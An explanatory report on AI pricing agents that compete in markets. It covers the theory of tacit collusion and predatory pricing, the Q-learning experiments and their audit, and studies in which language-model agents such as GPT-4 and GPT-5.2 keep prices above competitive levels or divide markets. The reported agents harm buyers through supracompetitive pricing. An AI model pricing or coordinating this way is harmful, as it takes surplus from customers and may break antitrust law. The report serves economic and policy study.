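# Competing AI agents in markets: collusion, predatory pricing and the ruin of rivals

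## When one seller's gain is another's loss

A pricing agent is a program that looks at recent prices and sales and sets the next price for its owner, usually without anyone approving each change. Such programs have been common for a decade. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices. Newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative-AI pricing tools.

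When rival firms each run an agent in the same market, the agents react to one another. They may end up keeping prices high together, or one may drive the other's firm out of business. In a financial market, one may profit from another's mistakes. At least one firm makes money in each case, but the money comes from different people.

### Who pays

Suppose 100 buyers each want one unit of a good that they value at 2 and that costs 1 to make. Each sale creates a gain of 1, and the price determines only how the buyer and seller split it. If all 100 buy, buyers and sellers together gain 100 at any price between 1 and 2.

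Now let two sellers, A and B, serve these buyers. The cheaper seller gets everyone, and equal prices split the market in half.

| Prices | A earns | B earns | Buyers keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.50 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Both charge 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| A charges 1.40, B 1.50 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| A charges 0.90, B 1.50 | −10 | 0 | 110 | 100 |
| A is alone and charges 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

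If both sellers raise their price from 1.50 to 2, each gains 25 and buyers lose 50. If A alone cuts its price from 1.50 to 1.40, A gains 15, B loses 25, and buyers gain the other 10. Sellers who raise prices together gain at buyers' expense, whereas a seller who competes for customers gains at its rival's expense, and part of the rival's loss goes to buyers.

A game is zero-sum when the players' gains and losses always add up to zero. The table is zero-sum among A, B and the buyers when gains and losses are measured as changes from any starting row. The game between the two sellers alone is not zero-sum. Their combined profit ranges from −10 to 100, so they can raise it by colluding.

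Two players in a strictly zero-sum game have no reason to collude, because whatever A wins, B loses. Any joint plan that raises A's payoff from *x* to *y* lowers B's from −*x* to −*y*, so they can never both prefer a new plan to their current one. By the minimax theorem, the starting point of *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), each player in a finite game of this kind also has a strategy that guarantees a certain value whatever the opponent does, so neither has to accept a worse deal. With a third player, two can gang up on one, an observation that *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) credits to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. Where the total is fixed, colluders therefore need a third party to lose. In a shop this is the customer, and in a financial market it is often the noise traders, who trade for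 reasons unrelated to an asset's value and on average lose to informed traders.

Real markets are rarely zero-sum. Trading fees take a little from every exchange, which makes trading nearly zero-sum. Retail markets are further from zero-sum because some buyers stop buying when the price rises. Suppose the 100 buyers' values are spread evenly between 1 and 2. At a price of 1, everyone buys, and the buyers get a total surplus of 50. At 1.50, the price that earns sellers the most, only 50 people buy. The sellers make a profit of 25, and the remaining buyers get a surplus of 12.50. Buyers have therefore lost 37.50, while sellers have gained only 25. The other 12.50 is lost to both sides because it was the value of trades that no longer happen.

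### Bertrand competition and the profit-gain index

Most experiments with pricing agents use a model that Joseph Bertrand described in 1883. Sellers choose their prices at the same moment, buyers respond, and each seller earns its margin times its sales:

profit of seller *i* = (*pᵢ* − *cᵢ*) × *qᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the seller's price, *cᵢ* the cost of one unit, and *qᵢ* the quantity sold, which depends on all sellers' prices. When goods are identical, as in the table, undercutting drives prices down almost to cost. If both sellers start at 2, A can cut its price to 1.99 and almost double its profit. B can then respond with 1.98, and the cuts stop only near 1, where a further cut would lose money. The prices at that point are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. The *competitive price* is the price in the Nash equilibrium of a single round.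 The *monopoly price*, here 2, maximises the sellers' combined profit. Any price above the competitive one is *supracompetitive*, whatever caused it.

Coarse price steps alone can raise the competitive price above cost. In the experimental market of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), two firms with no production costs each choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 and split a fixed number of buyers if they tie. If both charge 2, a firm that drops to 1 doubles its customers but halves its margin, so it gains nothing. A price of 2 is therefore already competitive, and only 3 and 4 suggest collusion.

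Differences between the goods lift it too. The usual way to model them is logit demand, under which a seller who charges slightly more than its rival loses some customers but keeps others:

*qᵢ* = exp((*aᵢ* − *pᵢ*)/μ) ÷ [ Σⱼ exp((*aⱼ* − *pⱼ*)/μ) + exp(*a₀*/μ) ]

The *aᵢ* stand for quality, μ for how different the goods are, and *a₀* for the appeal of buying nothing. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that as μ shrinks towards zero, the goods become perfect substitutes, and the cheapest seller again takes every sale. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, a unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is a little over 1.9. Fish and colleagues used the same market for their language-model agents, so the two sets of results are easy to compare.

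To put different markets on one scale, Calvano and colleagues use what is here the *profit-gain index*:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) ÷ (πᴹ − πᴺ)

π̄ is the sellers' average profit, πᴺ their profit in the one-round Nash equilibrium, and πᴹ their profit at the monopoly price. If competition would bring each seller 20, monopoly pricing 50, and the agents averaged 44, the index is 24/30, or 0.8. The measure has stuck: *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) has the same formula under the name "collusion index".

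The index needs careful reading because it tracks profit, which is nearly flat around the monopoly price. In the earlier example, where buyers' values run evenly from 1 to 2, a price of 1.40 is 80% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, yet it earns the sellers 24 out of a possible 25, an index of 0.96. A price of 1.60 also earns 24, so the index is the same whether sellers stopped short of the monopoly price or overshot it, although buyers are worse off at the higher price. Price steps matter again at the bottom of the scale. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the permitted prices do not include the exact competitive price, so two sellers who settled on the nearest step above it would score about 0.12.

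More importantly, a high index shows that profits are high without showing how they came about. Calvano and colleagues point to an early study in which Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak let learning programs choose how much to produce. The programs held back output, which raises prices, and they held back even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Programs like that cannot punish a rival, so they seem to have simply failed to learn the best strategy.

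### When a price cut stops paying

A seller can profit in a single round by undercutting a rival's high price. When sellers compete repeatedly, they have a reason not to undercut, because the rival can respond in later rounds. In *tacit collusion*, sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects a price cut to be punished. A *cartel* is a group of sellers that has explicitly agreed on prices or market shares, which antitrust law usually forbids.

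How patient do sellers have to be for the tacit version to hold? Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the answer for *n* sellers with identical goods and costs. Patience enters through the *discount factor* δ, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of one unit of profit in the next period against one unit now. Let Π be the whole market's profit per round at the high price. A seller who sticks to that price gets an equal share in every round:

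Π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π ÷ [*n*(1 − δ)]

A seller who cuts its price by a hair takes all of Π once. The others then switch to competitive pricing for ever, a response called a grim trigger, and with identical goods everyone's profit from then on is zero. So the seller leaves the high price alone if

Π ÷ [*n*(1 − δ)] ≥ Π, that is, if δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, and ten need 0.9. Extra sellers make collusion harder because each has a smaller share to protect and a larger share to take from rivals. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the market. Unequal shares also make collusion harder. A seller with share *s* needs δ ≥ 1 − *s*, so the smallest seller needs the highest discount factor. Unequal patience has a similar effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses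 a grim-trigger model in which two sellers have different discount factors, and the less patient one is more tempted to cut its price.

The threat of punishment also has to be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues require that the punishment cost a seller more than it gained by cutting its price, and that the other sellers want to carry out the punishment when the time comes. Permanent competitive pricing easily meets the second condition, because each seller's best reply to competitive pricing by everyone else is to price competitively too.

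Taken as a forecast, the condition predicts far too much collusion. With no risk and free access to credit, δ equals 1/(1 + *R*), where *R* is the interest rate between one round and the next. Two sellers can then collude at any rate up to 100% per round, and three at any rate up to 50%. When software reprices several times a day, the interest rate per round is close to zero, so the condition implies that a large number of sellers could hold the monopoly price. At δ = 0.95, a common setting in experiments, up to 20 sellers of identical goods could do so.

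The formula shows only that high prices can be an equilibrium. Competitive pricing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, and so are many prices in between. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) call repeated-game theory "an existence theory, not a selection theory". Which outcome a market reaches depends on how the sellers learn, and finding out requires running the learning rules. In their own market with identical goods, they paired seven standard learning rules in every combination, with ten million rounds per pairing. One of the rules, UCB, favours prices it has tried too few times to evaluate. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed close to the highest allowed.

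High prices can be stable even without threats, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* gives a readable account of the proof. One seller draws its price at random in every round, mostly from the high end, and ignores its rival. The other uses a learning rule of a type that brings prices down to the competitive level when both sellers use it. Because the first seller's price is so often high, the learner does best by charging a high price too. The sellers earn nearly equal profits, and neither would gain by switching to another algorithm. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Quanta that this should not count as collusion because collusion is "a two-way thing". That seems right under the definition above, since no punishment keeps the price up. But buyers still pay the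 high price, so the neutral word "supracompetitive" is worth keeping.

### Predatory pricing and exit

A seller can also give up profit now by charging low prices, in order to push a rival out and earn more afterwards. This is called *predatory pricing*, and the extra profit the seller earns once the rival has gone is called *recoupment*.

In the table's example, both sellers start by charging 1.50 and earning 25 a round. A then drops its price to 0.90 and takes every customer at a loss of 10 a round. Counting the 25 it no longer earns, A sacrifices 35 a round. B loses its 25, and the buyers are 60 better off, for now. Suppose B gives up after five rounds, by which time A has sacrificed 175. Alone in the market, A charges 2 and earns 100 a round, 75 more than before the price cut. It needs three rounds to come out ahead, or somewhat longer if it discounts the future heavily. If a new seller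 enters after two, A is 25 worse off than if it had kept its price at 1.50.

American law follows the same logic. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the US Supreme Court required a plaintiff to prove that a rival's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs and that the rival had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses. The second part cannot be proved where new sellers can enter easily, and it is hard to prove when the predator must share the later profits. Brown & Williamson had 11 to 12% of the cigarette market, so the Court estimated that each dollar it spent on predation would have had to produce about nine dollars of extra profit across the industry, with eight going to competitors who had risked nothing.

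The economic definition is wider than the legal one. If A charged 1.10, it would still earn 10 a round and leave B with nothing, so it would be sacrificing 15 without selling below cost. A judge would normally see that as ordinary competition, and might be right. Sacrifice is hard to identify from prices alone, so researchers who look for it in learned behaviour need a formal measure. A predatory price cut can also look identical to one that punishes a deviator, but punishment is meant to bring the rival back to the high price, while predation of the kind in the example is meant to remove the rival.

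*Exit* is a firm's permanent departure from the market, by choice, by rule or through bankruptcy. A seller that has a terrible month but stays open can match its rival's price the next month, punish the rival, or learn from the mistake, but a seller that exits earns nothing in every later round, however good its strategy would have been. It also can no longer retaliate, and the threat of retaliation was the only thing restraining the survivor. Buyers stop gaining from the price war on the same day. How long a seller can hold out depends on its cash and its running costs, and the standard experiments leave out both. Calvano and colleagues remark that fixed costs are irrelevant "as long as firms stay active", and in their market firms always do. Agents in such a market can therefore learn to collude or compete, but not to ruin each other.

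### How the agents choose a price

A Q-learning agent keeps a table. Each row is a situation, typically the prices that all sellers charged in the last round, and each column is a price the agent could charge now. The cell holds an estimate of what that price is worth in that situation, counting later profits too. With two sellers and 15 permitted prices, the set-up of Calvano and colleagues, there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. In most rounds the agent takes the price with the highest estimate in the current row. In the others it picks a price at random, very often at first and more rarely as time goes on, because it can only find out what a price is worth by trying it. After each round it corrects the one cell it has just used:

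new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.30 and the best estimate in the new row is 5.20. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 4.5 + 0.1 × (0.30 + 4.94), or about 5.02. The agent has no explicit model of a rival or a price war. Still, in the rows where the other seller has just cut its price, the highest estimates may end up at low prices. The agent then answers a price cut with a low price of its own, which works as a threat. An agent whose rows left out past prices could not respond this way. Learning is slow because only one cell changes per round, and there is no general guarantee that the estimates converge, because the rival is also learning and so what counts as a good price keeps changing.

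A language-model agent has no such table. In the design of Fish and colleagues, a program sends the model a new text every round. The text gives the goal (to maximise the user's profit in the long run), the cost of a unit, and wording meant to discourage absurdly high prices. It also includes a record of up to 100 past rounds, with everyone's prices and the agent's own sales and profit. The model explains its reasoning, writes down plans and insights for its next turn, and names a price. It keeps no memory between calls, so anything it worked out earlier survives only if it is in those notes or visible in the record. The text contains no demand formula and no mention that the competitor is a machine or that a price cut could be punished. Keppo and colleagues make their agents patient or short-sighted by changing the time horizon in the instructions, whereas a Q-learning agent has δ as a number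 in its update rule. In one version that Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested, the model is called only every 25 rounds. It reads a summary and replies with a set of probabilities, from which the program draws the prices until the next call. Because the model has already been trained on human writing, very likely including textbook accounts of price wars, it doesn't need a long period of random prices before it can start. Fish and colleagues ran each of their markets for 300 rounds, while Q-learning agents typically need hundreds of thousands.

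## Two self-teaching pricing programs that settle on high prices

Researchers had let learning programs compete in simulated markets long before 2020, but they mostly recorded where prices ended up. Calvano and colleagues also studied what kept them there. They trained pairs of Q-learning agents until prices settled well above the competitive level, then forced one agent to undercut the other. The other agent responded by cutting its own price. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had taught themselves to punish undercutting, which would make the high prices tacit collusion and not just a failure to compete. Others have since reproduced the high prices repeatedly, but the punishment is much more doubtful. The best evidence against it is an audit from November 2026.

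### Training the agents

The market is the logit duopoly from the previous section, with a quality of 2 for both goods, μ at 0.25 and *a₀* at 0. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel calculate in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), a critique of the experiment, that each seller earns 0.2229 a round at the competitive price of 1.473 and 0.3375 at the monopoly price of 1.925. The agents choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, a range that extends slightly below the competitive price and above the monopoly price. They remember only the two prices from the last round, and their discount factor is 0.95.

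In round *t*, an agent picks a price at random with probability exp(−β*t*). In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β is 0.000004, so two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% after a million. Over a whole session, random choices alone lead the agent to visit each cell of its table about 20 times. Training ends once neither agent's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds in a row. Depending on β, that takes from about 400,000 rounds, or 46 years at one price an hour, to several million.

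The reason it takes so long is visible in a single update. It is easiest to follow in a version of the market with only two prices, which den Boer and colleagues studied because it is small enough to solve completely. An agent's profit per round is:

| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Agent charges 1.473 | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

Each cell starts at the value its price would have if the rival picked at random for ever. For the high price, this is the average of 0.3375 and 0.1180 divided by 1 − 0.95, or 4.555. For the low price it is 5.908, so at first the agent prefers the low price everywhere. Now suppose both sellers charged the high price last round and both happen to pick it again. By the update rule from the previous section, with the learning rate α at 0.15, the estimate for the high price becomes

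0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.764

If the rival had undercut instead, the profit would have been 0.1180 and the new estimate 4.731. The new estimate is thus only 0.033 higher when the rival keeps its price up, and the estimate for the low price is still more than 1.1 above it. The agent needs many more such rounds, and early on they occur only when both sellers happen to try the high price at once. With the schedule that den Boer and colleagues used for the two-price market, the chance of that falls from 2% around round 12,000 to under 0.01% by round 40,000.

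Calvano and colleagues' agents, which chose among 15 prices, still reached high prices in almost every session. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the profit-gain index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, and it averaged 0.85 in the main version. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37% they settled on two different constant prices, and in the rest prices cycled. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

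### The forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues overrode one trained agent for a single round, making it charge the price that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. They then let it return to its own table. The rival followed its own table throughout.

In sessions where both sellers had settled at 1.78, the rival lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, in the round after the cut, almost regardless of how deep the cut had been. The agent that had undercut also kept its price low, and then both prices rose back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut cost the undercutting agent 3 to 4% of its discounted profit and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The agents never learned a grim trigger, a strategy that responds to any price cut with permanently low prices. A plausible reason, given by Calvano and colleagues, is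 that the other agent's random prices during training would soon have set it off and kept both sellers at low prices.

High prices also mostly disappeared where punishment could not work. Agents without memory cannot respond to a price cut, and their index ended only slightly above the 0.12 that the price steps alone can produce. Short-sighted agents give little weight to later losses, and the index fell steadily with the discount factor, reaching 0.16 at δ = 0.35. It rose a little again below that, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. The agents also seemed to be playing well. In about half of the sessions, neither could have earned more by changing its prices, and on average an agent gave up only 0.2% of its profit by not pricing optimally.

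### Frozen agents meet strangers

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market for two million rounds each. They then froze the tables, so the agents no longer learned or experimented, and repeated the forced cut. They reproduced the published result. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006.

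Then they forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, which can only help the rival. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and the same recovery followed. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had already found this response in the same market. This result alone doesn't rule out punishment, because a rule of starting a price war after any departure from the usual price can be an equilibrium. But Epivent and Lambin knew of no human cartel that behaves this way.

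The agents did badly against an opponent that actually punishes price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a grim-trigger program, which permanently lowers its price once a rival undercuts it, and started it at the high price. Of the 2,048 trained agents, 1,577 undercut it within four rounds and never returned to high prices. An agent that had learned how threats work should have kept its price high. Against nine scripted opponents, some harsh and some harmless, the agents' prices were low in every case.

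The return to high prices is also weak evidence. With frozen tables, the last two prices fully determine the next two, so a pair moves along fixed paths through its 225 situations. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every path ends at the same price or cycle, so prices would come back after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues saw nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions and took it to mean that the agents could restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled tables with random numbers, and those pairs came back to their starting prices 70% of the time, in 14 rounds on average, against 99% and 5 rounds for trained pairs. Training makes the return more frequent and faster, but much of the pattern appears without any learning.

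A table with a one-round memory is large enough to hold a proper punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand into tables of the same size, one that punishes for as long as the rival undercuts and one that punishes forever, and both worked. The learned tables look nothing like these two. Away from the usual prices, their responses are close to random. The rank correlation between an agent's responses and the most profitable one-round responses averaged 0.18, and for some agents it was strongly negative.

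In the most telling test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from separate training runs. They scored the average price, not profit, on a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. Agents that had trained together scored 0.669, while the new pairs scored 0.134, with 7.4% of them pricing below the competitive level. Pairing agents that had previously settled at the same price made no difference. If both sellers charge the average price, these scores correspond to profit-gain indices of about 0.87 and 0.22.

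That is very close to what Calvano and colleagues found in 2020, when re-matching their own agents cut the index from 0.85 to about 0.20. They left learning switched on, so their agents then recovered to a somewhat lower index than before, in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that the agents bring nothing useful to a new partner and have to rebuild the high price from scratch. They also cite an earlier experiment by Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn in which high prices survived a change of partner when each agent remembered only its own last price, and so could not see or punish a rival's price cut.

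The finding that undercutting is unprofitable held up only for the kind of cut that Calvano and colleagues had tried. A one-round cut followed by a return to the old table lost money in 92% of pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then computed the most profitable plan against each frozen partner, allowing for all of the partner's reactions. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the agent's actual behaviour. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already using their most profitable plan, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

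These figures are hard to reconcile with the loss of 0.2% in the original paper. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the earlier calculation as letting an agent change one price before it goes back to following its own table. A profitable plan may need several unusual prices in a row, and the table performs worst in those situations. Their training also differed from the original in having a fixed length and a restart every 10,000 rounds. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%, though five pairs is a small sample. Nobody in a real market would know a rival's complete table, so 17.5% is an upper limit on what an opponent could gain, not a forecast. It is still the right figure for testing whether punishment makes undercutting unprofitable.

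### Failed learning or real collusion

Incomplete learning might keep the price high if threats don't. As random pricing fades, the two agents spend nearly all their time around their usual prices, and the cells for other situations keep old or poorly tested estimates. An agent never finds a profitable way to undercut because it has stopped trying. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are right about everything it sees, but any wrong beliefs about other situations go untested. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this best describes the trained pairs.

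Den Boer and colleagues used the two-price market to count how often this happens. In 1,000 sessions, about 43% of pairs ended in an equilibrium with some form of punishment and about 4% in permanent competition. The other 53% reached no equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices were not supported by an effective threat of punishment.

They also constructed a pair of strategies that would pass the forced-cut test without being collusive. Both sellers charge the low price after a round in which only A charged it, and the high price after any other round. If A undercuts, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price. This looks exactly like punishment, because undercutting loses A money unless it is very impatient. But if B undercuts, A doesn't respond. B can undercut in every round and earn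 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, while A earns 0.1180, about half its competitive profit. A test that forces only A to cut its price would miss this.

Den Boer and colleagues make two further criticisms of the 2020 paper. The 15 prices lie mostly above the competitive level, so two agents that always chose among them at random would already have an index of about 0.5. And an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 earns less than 0.1% of its total discounted profit after round 165, long before any collusion could begin. A firm that changes prices daily would have a discount factor much nearer to 1, but in the two-price market the share of collusive equilibria fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1. The 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* keeps the main conclusion that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that don't matter to the firm.

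John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that high prices can depend on how an agent updates its table. If short-sighted agents also correct the cells for prices they did not charge, prices fall to the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that the agents in that work explored differently, trying prices mechanically rather than at random. An agent can do this if all its estimates start very high, because each price it tries then earns less than estimated and the agent moves on to the next. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that some learning rules produce high prices even where collusion is impossible, which they call spurious collusion. They maintain that agents that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

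Their best evidence is still the effect of memory and patience. High prices disappear when punishment becomes impossible, which would be hard to explain if they were only a result of poor learning. But an agent without memory also learns far better, because it has 15 cells to learn instead of 3,375, so the memory comparison doesn't isolate the effect of punishment. The effect of patience is harder to attribute to poor learning, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit doesn't address it because they ran everything at δ = 0.95.

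Calvano and colleagues also pointed out in 2020 that after a small forced cut, both sellers went below the reduced price in the next round. They argued that a system drifting back to its resting point would not do that, but a system with badly trained cells might. According to den Boer and colleagues, the best price against a rival that still chooses at random is about 1.58. An agent may set a price near that in a situation it has hardly visited since the random phase. This would explain why the rival drops to about 1.54 after a cut of any size, and to about 1.51 after a rise.

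The agents' reactions make a simple price cut unprofitable, so in that limited sense they work something like punishment. But the agents' behavior with unfamiliar opponents and with the grim trigger doesn't fit the stronger claim that each agent has learned a rule for disciplining rivals. High prices don't require such a rule, as the previous section's proof about algorithms without threats showed.

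### Neural networks and other settings

Tables are impractical for a real shop with many products and changing costs. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) tested two common methods, DQN and PPO. DQN is a relative of Q-learning, while PPO adjusts the agent's behaviour directly. Three or five sellers with a unit cost of 1 competed for 200 buyers. At each step, a seller kept its price or moved it up or down by one of three amounts. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes of 365 steps.

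Prices ended up high with both methods and both numbers of sellers. In the runs where sellers could see each other's prices, the average was above 1.50, which the paper gives as the monopoly price and which no cartel would choose to exceed. Prices also stayed high in runs where each agent saw only its own price. Schlechtinger and colleagues take this as a sign that collusion is robust, but it is at least as much a sign of failed learning. An agent that cannot see a rival's price cut cannot respond to it in the next step, so the threat of retaliation that usually sustains collusion is missing.

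Some of these high prices may not be above the competitive level. The study compares all prices with a competitive price of 1.01, which is right when the cheapest seller gets every buyer. In another of its settings, buyers spread across all the sellers but favour the cheaper ones. By the paper's formulas, all 200 buyers in that setting buy something whatever the prices, and a seller whose two rivals charge 1.60 earns the most by also charging 1.60. The competitive price there is therefore 1.60. High prices are stronger evidence of pricing above the competitive level when the cheapest seller gets every buyer. The agents kept prices high in that setting too, though prices swung more and profits were lower.

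Q-learning results also vary a good deal with the settings. Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), in which sellers take turns setting prices, finds collusive equilibria when there are few possible prices. When there are many, it finds uneven price cycles that are still above the competitive level. Finer price steps weakened coordination in the audit too. The audit's price-scale score fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100, and the latter is equivalent to about 0.37 on a profit-gain index. Calvano and colleagues still found an index of 0.70 with 100 prices. Training length may explain the gap. A table for 100 prices has a million cells, so the audit's two million rounds allow about two visits to each, whereas Calvano and colleagues continued training until behaviour was stable.

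Most of these experiments also give every seller the same program with the same settings. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) let the settings differ between sellers and found that the sellers then had difficulty reaching a state where all of them earned profits above the competitive level. High profits returned only with a more elaborate agent that also models its rivals' behaviour. Competing firms are unlikely to choose identical learning rates and exploration schedules by chance, so experiments with identical agents probably overstate how easily simple Q-learners would settle on high prices in practice.

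### What a newcomer can take

Whether two sellers holding a high price really punish undercutting matters most to a third firm thinking of entering the market. If they punish it effectively, undercutting them starts a price war that costs the newcomer more than it gains, so the newcomer does better to match their price. If they have merely stopped experimenting with other prices, the newcomer can undercut them and keep the profit.

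The average gain of 17.5% in the audit contradicts Calvano and colleagues' belief that trained agents left little to exploit, "no matter how smart the opponent is". Even an opponent that knows nothing about the agents can earn more than they do. Den Boer and colleagues matched a Q-learning agent with Exp3, a standard learning rule that keeps no record of rivals' prices and shifts towards whichever of its own prices have earned well. They measured discounted profit on the same scale as the profit-gain index, with a discount factor of 0.9999. Two Q-learning agents scored 0.49 each. When Exp3 replaced one of them, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learning agent dropped to 0.26. At a discount factor of 0.95 there was almost no difference, because too few rounds counted for either program to learn much. The Q-learning agent was also still choosing most of its prices at random, so the result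 shows how vulnerable Q-learning is during training, not how easily a newcomer could break up a settled high price.

Entry makes coordination harder. Calvano and colleagues let an extra seller enter and leave the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. This reduced collusion more than any of their other variations. The index fell below 0.60, sellers responded to undercutting with only mild price cuts, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

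The advantage may not last, because incumbents that keep learning can adapt to the newcomer. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the 2020 results as showing that re-matched agents needed tens of thousands of rounds to return to high prices. In a financial market, where Q-learning traders can act many times a second, that could take less than a day. A shop that changes its prices once an hour would need more than a year for the first 10,000 rounds, and would earn less throughout. The sellers in these experiments can survive the wait because they have no rent to pay and cannot go bankrupt.

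## Language models setting prices against each other

Language-model agents can set prices without the long training that Q-learning agents need. When Fish and colleagues put them into the duopoly from the previous section, prices were well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Researchers took longer to find out whether the agents also punish undercutting, and the most thorough test dates from October 2026.

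### Two prompts in one duopoly

The market has the same costs and demand as before, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Fish and colleagues multiplied sales by 100 because a model can make more sense of "80.4 units sold" than of 0.804. On that scale, each seller earns 22.29 a round at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. In two thirds of the markets they also multiplied all prices by 3.2 or 10, in case the model was biased towards particular numbers, and converted the results back.

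Each agent works from the record of past rounds and its own notes, and the agents can communicate only through their prices. They all have the same long-run profit goal and the same advice to explore many pricing strategies. Fish and colleagues varied a few phrases to create two versions of the prompt, which this report calls the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. The profit prompt adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt allows risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentions price wars, retaliation or cooperation.

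The original runs used a 2023 version of GPT-4, with 21 markets for each prompt. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the average profit of 28.6 gives a profit-gain index of 0.55. Prices were clearly higher with the profit prompt, some above the monopoly level, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues asked the agents with the profit prompt whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, they consistently answered yes, so they were not missing this information. In markets with one agent of each kind, both sellers still priced above the competitive level, but the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival.

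Telling the agents to be impatient had no visible effect on their prices. By the theory in the first section, sellers who care less about later profits should find it harder to collude. To test this, Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that profit now is always better than profit later. The average price in 12 markets was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original prompt, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. They speculate that merely mentioning the future made the model pay more attention to it. Telling a model to be impatient is therefore not equivalent to lowering the discount factor in a Q-learning update.

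GPT-4 is now outdated, but newer models also set high prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model released two months earlier. Across 21 markets, the price averaged 1.79 and the profit 27.19, an index of 0.43. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every market, each would have earned about 32.5, so some markets must have had prices above the monopoly level or a wide gap between the two sellers' prices. The average therefore describes few of the markets well. Fish and colleagues also report that, in a follow-up study, they found supracompetitive pricing to varying degrees in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

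Wording also mattered in a different kind of market. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two Gemini agents decide how much to produce of two products, with prices depending on total supply. Firms in such a market can earn more if each takes one product. Suppose a product's price is 12 minus the total quantity and production is free. If both firms make both products, each does best by making 4 units of each, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16 per product, or 32 in all. If they divide the products, each firm makes 6 units of its product, the price rises to 6, and each earns 36.

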